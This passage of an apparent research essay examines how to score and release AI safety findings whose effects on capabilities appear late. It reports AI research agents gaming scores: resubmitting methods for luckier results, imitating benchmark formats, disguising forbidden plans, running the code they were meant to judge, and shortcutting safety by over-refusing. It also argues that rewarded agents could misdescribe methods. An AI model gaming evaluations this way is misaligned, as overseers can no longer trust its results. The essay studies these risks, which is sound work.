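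| Months since start | Findings so far | Effects they will eventually have | Effects that have appeared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3,000 | 300 | 35 | 11.5% |
| 12 | 6,000 | 600 | 128 | 21.3% |
| 24 | 12,000 | 1,200 | 441 | 36.8% |
| 36 | 18,000 | 1,800 | 868 | 48.2% |

One advantage of producing more findings is having more early effects to learn from. After six months, the larger programme has seen 35, while a programme producing 5 findings a month would probably have seen none.

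But those 35 are a poor sample. Their average lag is only about two months, because slower effects have not had time to appear. A scorer trained on them would become good at recognising quick effects, such as a prompt that somebody tries the following week, but would learn nothing about slow ones, such as preference training for language models. It would also treat the other 265 findings as harmless, and so learn to give low scores to findings with slow effects. If no effect can appear within six months of publication, as in one version of the earlier censoring example, the scorer would have no examples of effects to learn from.

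Agents can produce many more findings before anyone notices a mistake in the scoring. If reviewers discover after two years that their scorer consistently misses one kind of effect, they will have 12,000 scores to reconsider, and other developers may already have used some of the findings.

### Similar agents make similar mistakes

Large numbers of findings are harder to handle when errors in judging them don't cancel out, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that these errors often won't. They are writing about safety assessments that combine many pieces of automated research, and they worry most about tasks that have no clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge. Predicting a finding's effect on capabilities years ahead seems to be such a task, so much of their argument applies to it.

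Copies of one model share the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of capability effects. Together they would miss only 4% if their errors were independent, but they might still miss nearly 20% if they were copies of the same model.

Adding more copies helps surprisingly little. If n estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

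n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent estimates. With 150 estimates and a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), this is about 3.3, and no number of further copies would raise it above 3.4.

Both Anthropic studies found that agents tend to come up with similar ideas. In the August study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference training. Chen and colleagues also gave five agents on a jailbreak team five different human ideas to start from. The team's methods were more varied at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, the methods were about as varied as if 92% came from one family and 8% from another. But in the April study, different starting points kept the agents' ideas varied and greatly improved their results, so convergence may depend on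 the problem and on how researchers set up the team.

Agents that use similar methods don't necessarily make similar mistakes, and neither study measured how closely the agents' errors matched. But the August study used Opus 4.8 both to do the research and to approve the code, so if the agents had overlooked a wider use for one of their methods, the reviewer might well have overlooked it too.

Bowkis and colleagues add that more research puts pressure on human reviewers to check each piece quickly. They also expect some of the agents' errors to be unlike human errors, and so harder for people to spot. In most sciences, later results expose such errors. Where that correction takes years, a large body of work can depend on the same mistake before anyone notices it.

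### When the score becomes a reward

Agents that receive a score will look for ways to raise it, including some that have little to do with what the score is supposed to measure. In April, one agent ignored the weak teacher because the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right. Another found that it could run the code it was supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented this kind of gaming only when the limit was extremely strict, such as ten across hundreds of hours.

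In August, a monitor found cheating attempts in 39 of the 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, and Anthropic cautions that this may not work as well with future models.

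Agents that don't cheat can also produce methods that score well on one benchmark but poorly on others. Chen and colleagues had one team work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark and made results worse by 11.9% on a third.

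They also ran a larger experiment in which 12 agents worked for a week on all ten failures in a 32-billion-parameter model. The easiest way to make the model look safer was to have it refuse more requests, so the researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 but broke this rule. The best version that passed scored 21.6, and its refusal rating was as high as the rule allowed, because long searches tend to find versions that only just satisfy a rule.

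Suppose a programme rewarded agents for findings with little predicted effect on capabilities. An agent could learn to describe a general procedure as a narrow fix for flattery, or to prefer methods whose gains show up on tests the reviewers don't run. It could do this without intending to deceive. If the agents try 150 methods and keep those with the lowest predicted effect, they will tend to keep the ones whose effect the scorer underestimates.

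Chen and colleagues guarded against this problem in their safety scores by keeping one benchmark secret. Reviewers could keep some capability tests secret too, but these would measure only immediate gains. Reviewers can properly check a prediction about late effects only years afterwards, and the agents will have received thousands of rewards by then.

### Can agents test findings in bulk?

The agents that create the backlog could also help reduce it. Reviewers could ask them to look for ways to use each new safety method to make models more capable. At the April study's cost of $22 an hour, eight hours of this work per finding would cost $176. For 500 findings a month, the total would be $88,000, which a leading developer could easily afford.

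This would work best when an effect already exists but nobody has looked for it, as with step-by-step prompting and AI feedback. Agents could probably have found both effects after a short delay instead of many months, giving the scorer an outcome to learn from.

Agents can't shorten the delay by testing findings in bulk if a method needs larger models or another ingredient that is still missing. Bulk testing would therefore settle the quick cases and leave a backlog of mostly slow ones.

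Using an agent to predict a safety method's effect on capabilities could also cause that effect. An agent that finds a way to improve reasoning with a safety method has done capabilities research, and the effect will come sooner if anyone acts on the finding. Reviewers who keep the finding private get a warning without giving other developers the idea, but their own company would still know about it.

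Chen and colleagues also propose AI forecasters and quick surrogate measures, but both would still need data on late capability effects to predict them.

### Are most findings too minor to matter?

Another reply is that nobody needs to follow 12,000 findings, because most are small variations on a few ideas. The August results support this. If 500 methods a month belong to ten families, reviewers could follow the families instead, and Little's law would give 240 open cases. Many methods within a family also perform about equally well. On a prompt injection audit where lower scores are safer, a method near the bottom of the rankings scored 7.8, one in the middle scored 2.5 and the winner scored 2.1. The failed production test in April also suggests that many of these findings will never affect a leading model.

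Grouping findings would make the work manageable, but someone has to recognise which differences are minor. In the sycophancy experiments, adding one term to the training objective raised the share of the safety gap closed from 4.5% to 18.7%. A reviewer who had grouped both versions as "fine-tuning on the model's own answers" would have missed the change that mattered most.

Minor findings might also add up. If each of 500 findings a month made training 0.01% more efficient, and the gains multiplied, training would be about 82% more efficient after a year. No test of a single finding could detect an effect that small. The gains would almost certainly overlap, as they did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, so the real total would be lower. Reviewers could look for the combined effect by training one model with a whole year's findings and another without them.

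## How should findings be scored and released before their effects are known?

Reviewers have to score a safety finding, and researchers have to decide whether to publish it, long before anyone knows how it will affect capabilities. Both can prepare for being wrong. Reviewers can set dates to revisit the score, test the finding on larger models, pay people to look for capability uses, study a random sample of findings closely, and record forecasts to grade later. Researchers can publish in stages, because they can't take back a published result.

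### Provisional scores

A provisional score should give the probability of a specific event by a set date, because nobody can tell later whether a label like "low risk" was right. For example, a score might be a 12% chance that somebody will publicly show, within 48 months, that the method raises an AI agent's success rate by five percentage points.

The score also needs a range. A useful range is one that the reviewer expects to contain the score after the next check four times out of five. Today's score should equal the average of the possible later scores, weighted by likelihood. For example, if the next check has a 20% chance of raising the score to 20% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 10%, today's score should be (0.2 × 20%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 12%. A reviewer who gives a score of 5% but expects every likely result to raise it should raise it now.

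Without fixed dates for rescoring, reviewers will tend to go back only to findings that have been in the news. Scheduled reviews take time, though. If 500 findings arrive each month and reviewers score each one at publication and three more times, they will eventually do 2,000 reviews a month. At half an hour each, that is full-time work for about six people.

The most likely failure is that a busy team renews old scores without rechecking them. Giving each rescoring to someone who hasn't seen the earlier score would help.

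### Testing at several model sizes

A reviewer can apply a method to models of different sizes to see whether its benefit grows. In an invented example, researchers train models with and without a method, using 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. The compute-equivalent gains are 1.05, 1.10 and 1.16, so the gain grows by about 5% with every tenfold increase in computation. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the predicted gain is 1.16 × 1.05⁶, or about 1.6. If the experiments are too noisy to rule out growth of 0% or 10% per step, the prediction could range from 1.2 to 2.1.

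The largest size accounts for about 90% of the computation in this example. Reviewers can therefore repeat the small runs several times to measure the noise with little extra computation, but adding the next larger size would take about ten times as much as the largest one so far. For methods that only need fine-tuning or a prompt, reviewers can avoid most of this computation by using open models that already come in several sizes.

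Extrapolation fails when a method works only above a certain model size, as with step-by-step prompting. The score should therefore state the largest model size tested. Findings that don't change a model, such as the discovery of induction heads, can't be tested this way.

### Paying people to look for uses

Before release, a developer can give a small team the method, a fixed budget and a bonus for any measured gain in capability. AI agents could run a rougher version of this test for a few hundred dollars.

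A search that finds no effect on capabilities is only moderately reassuring. Suppose 10% of findings will have an effect and the search would uncover half of those effects. A finding still has a 5.3% chance of a later effect if the search uncovers nothing. If the search would uncover only 30% of effects, because many depend on larger models or missing ingredients, the chance is 7.2%.

Like a search by AI agents, a successful search by the team can bring the capability forward, and competitors can learn where to look just from hearing that it succeeded. The team should stop improving the method once it has shown a gain on a small model, and should work separately from the people who build products. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Stephen Casper suggested that people who work on risky findings should have no stake in potential windfalls from them. That would be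 hard to arrange inside a company that pays its staff partly in shares.

### Random audits

If reviewers examine only findings with high scores, they will never discover harmful findings that were mistakenly scored low. They can avoid this by drawing a random sample from all findings and studying each sampled finding for about a week. At 500 findings a month, a 2% sample means ten audits a month, or work for two or three people. Reviewers should then follow the sampled findings to their closing dates. After a few years, this would give an estimate of how often safety findings affect capabilities and how long the effects take to appear, which the four histories can't provide.

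The estimate would be rough. If reviewers follow 100 low-scored findings and none has an effect, the true rate could still be about 3%.

Rare, very large effects are a bigger problem. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan argue that a few findings account for most of the impact, so we can learn little about a major publication from five minor ones that did no harm. If one finding in 1,000 matters enormously, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one. Reviewers can reduce this problem by auditing every finding that looks foundational and one in 20 of the rest, then counting each audited finding from the second group 20 times when they calculate overall rates. This works only if they can recognise a foundational finding.

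### Forecasts that someone will grade

Reviewers, outside experts and AI models can each write down a probability before the outcome is known. When a case closes, the Brier score for a forecast p is

(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose 10 of 100 findings have an effect. A forecaster who said 10% for all of them averages 0.090. Another said 30% for 20 findings, six of which had an effect, and 5% for the other 80, four of which did. That forecaster averages 0.080. The second set of forecasts is much more useful, but the scores are so close that it would take many closed cases to tell skill from luck.

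Forecasting takes little time, and recorded forecasts stop people from claiming afterwards that they knew what a finding would do. But the forecasts can't be graded until years later, and a correct one will look wrong if a developer uses the method secretly. Withholding a finding also changes its outcome, so a forecast should state what would happen if the finding were public. Reviewers can grade only forecasts about findings that were made public.

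### One method over 48 months

Suppose researchers publish a way to train AI agents to notice when their instructions don't cover a situation and to ask a person before continuing. The stated purpose is safety, but the method could also make agents more capable. An agent that knows when it is stuck could look for more information instead of asking, and so finish more long tasks.

The score is the probability that, by month 48, someone publicly shows that this method or a direct descendant raises a general-purpose agent's success rate by at least five points. All the results are invented.

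| Month | What reviewers measure | Result | Score and range | What would have changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | General benchmarks at three model sizes; a short search for uses | No clear gain; search finds nothing | 12% (8–20%) | A gain that clearly grew with size: about 35% |
| 6 | The same tests on newer models; papers that build on the method | A two-point gain on the strongest model | 20% (8–60%) | No gain and no follow-up work: about 10% |
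| 24 | Published descendants; a new search with better agents | Another group has agents look things up instead of asking, and gains four points | 55% | No descendants: about 8% |
| 48 | Whether the event has happened | A developer reports a seven-point gain in month 39 | Closed: yes | No report: closed, no effect shown |

The Brier scores for the three forecasts are 0.77, 0.64 and 0.20. The poor first score alone doesn't show that the reviewer made a mistake, because events with a 12% chance should happen about one time in eight.

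If nobody had reported a gain by month 48, the right entry would be "no effect shown by month 48", since "harmless" would be too strong. Counting from the starting dates used earlier, a check at month 24 would have come after the first demonstrations for step-by-step prompting, induction heads and AI feedback, and a check at month 48 would have come after the first for preference training in language models. Closing the cases at month 48 would still have missed o1 by two months and ChatGPT by 18.

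### Who should see a risky result first?

Hobbhahn and Chan propose differential publishing, in which researchers would publish low-risk work widely but first show work with high capability potential to a few trusted people and organisations. They could post work between these extremes on a specialist forum, where more of the readers care about alignment, before releasing it as a preprint or presenting it at a conference.

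They consider foundational insights the riskiest, because these could change how people design or train models, and detection methods such as probes less risky. The judgement about probes looks weaker since Goodfire used them in 2026 as a training reward that takes little compute. This also shows why scores should be reviewed at later dates.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, would go further. If he could coordinate everyone, interpretability researchers would share their work freely with each other but with no one else, and would promise not to use it for capabilities until people understand intelligence much better. He thought the field was not yet close to insights dangerous enough to need this. Another researcher quoted alongside him wanted people to make the necessary agreements early, including informal ones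 that rely on honour, because building trust later would use up valuable time.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, opposes secrecy because he wants a large, thriving field that includes academics. He thinks researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities, and he counts induction heads as one that would. But he thinks less direct effects, such as attracting people to the field or producing an insight that someone else builds on, are too hard to track, and that worrying about them is paralysing. He believes that choosing what to research matters more than choosing whether to publish, since work that is harmful to publish was probably the wrong work to do. Casper largely agrees with this last point.

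Some commenters on the post thought the question was minor. One argued that publishing helps safety more than anything else because so few people work on interpretability compared with capabilities. The commenter wrote that once researchers have decided not to aim at capabilities, the side effects "probably don't matter ex ante", meaning before anyone knows the outcome. Another replied that the scientists who discovered nuclear fission weren't trying to build weapons, and guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%.

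The sceptical commenter is probably right about most findings, but one finding can have a large effect even when the average is small. If 999 of 1,000 findings have no effect and one brings dangerous systems forward by a week, the average is ten minutes per finding. Few people would bother to score findings for an effect that small, but many would want to identify the one that made a week's difference. The sceptics' case is therefore a better argument for keeping the first check quick than for skipping it.

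### Two organisations that chose secrecy

MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (November 2018) announced that most of its results would stay internal unless someone made a specific decision to release them. MIRI explained why with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits for a result, which makes a computation safer but never faster, so publishing a safety idea like it would carry no risk. Probability theory isn't needed to run an image classifier, but it was central to how people invented machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell which of the two its own ideas would resemble, and concluded that this called for "potentially very long delays".

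MIRI also reported that its researchers thought more freely in closed meetings, because they no longer had to consider in advance where an idea might lead. It expected working privately to substantially hurt recruitment, funding and outside feedback. It added that releasing a result later gives others less time to build on it and makes duplicated work more likely.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, as saying that MIRI's decision to keep research private was useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences. That data proved hard to interpret. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020) said that the closed research its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed", but Soares didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying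 theory. More outside criticism might have exposed a flaw sooner, but nobody can test that, and outsiders can't judge how the unpublished work would have affected capabilities.

The AI safety company Conjecture set more detailed rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (July 2022). The policy classifies every project as secret (shared with named people), private (shared with named groups) or public. Projects that could conceivably advance capabilities start as secret. Moving a project from private to public requires agreement from everyone on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. The policy even covers Conjecture's interest in using a published technique to train networks faster.

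Project leaders review their access lists every quarter. This resembles a fixed rescoring date, but the policy requires them to check who has access, not to reassess how dangerous the information is.

Conjecture limits access because secrets leak. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74%. It falls to 21% at 95% each, and to 4% at 90%. The same arithmetic applies to Hobbhahn and Chan's trusted circle, so the circle has to stay small or the delay has to be short.

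### What leading developers do

Large developers publish a good deal of safety research, though paper counts can't show how much they have held back. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing. RLHF and Constitutional AI, which are both alignment training methods, also affected capabilities.

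*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication, reportedly to stay ahead of competitors. In *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of a Norwegian start-up told The Next Web that researchers across industries would have less access to DeepMind's work.

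*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post based partly on conversations with staff, collected accounts from three companies. A former OpenAI employee wrote that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. A current employee said that most of its research on extreme risks was published, but another former employee had met resistance to publishing such work. Researchers at Anthropic described a policy of publishing safety work even at a commercial cost. They said the company decided case by case, weighing the benefit of publishing against capability risks and the effort of writing up the work. These accounts are anecdotal, and some are from 2023.

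Companies have both safety and commercial reasons to withhold the same result. A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* observed that scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) is useful for capabilities, so companies probably don't want to publish it by default. But a company that withholds such a method can still use it. Its rivals then lose the safety benefit, while its own models may still become more capable. Withholding can slow capabilities only if the company also refrains from using the method to make its models more capable.

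The post's author hopes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, can pass safety research between rivals. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to share information through it about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, but the public description of the agreement doesn't appear to cover methods for making models safer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that by April 2026 three of them were using the Forum to detect competitors copying their models, so rivals can evidently share sensitive information when it suits them all.

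Release practices were still mixed in 2026. Anthropic published its two studies of automated alignment researchers but redacted much of METR's evidence on how fast Anthropic's research was moving.

### When is a delay worth its cost?

Researchers can release a delayed finding at any time, but they can't undo the release, because other people will have copies and anyone who remembers the method can rebuild it. The same is true each time they share a finding with a wider audience, which favours starting with a small one when the risk is unclear.

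The asymmetry is only partial, because nobody can recover the time lost to a delay. If a safety method would be ready 12 months before dangerous systems arrive, holding it back for six months loses half its benefit.

A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let B be the number of months in which people could use the method if researchers released it now, and d the length of the delay. The method has a probability p of a harmful capability effect, and H is the size of that harm, measured in months of safety benefit. During the delay, reviewers would detect a share q of harmful methods and withhold them for good. Releasing now is worth B − pH on average. Waiting is worth (1 − pq)(B − d) − p(1 − q)H, which is better when

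pq[H − (B − d)] > d.

The table uses B = 24 months and p = 10%.

| Delay | Share of harmful methods detected | Waiting is better if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 43 months of benefit |
| 6 months | 50% | 138 months of benefit |
| 6 months | 10% | 618 months of benefit |

If reviewers would detect nothing, q is 0 and waiting is always worse than releasing, ignoring any value in postponing the harm itself. A delay long enough to run the benchmarks and search for uses is therefore easy to justify, but an open-ended delay to look for slow effects is much harder to justify. Slow effects usually appear only after other people have built on a result, which they can't do while it is secret.

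The case for waiting is weaker if another group is about to publish the same method, because a delay would then slow safety researchers and prevent little harm. Waiting is easier to justify if the method is shared with trusted researchers in the meantime. If they can get a third of its benefit during a six-month delay, safety research loses the equivalent of four months of benefit instead of six.
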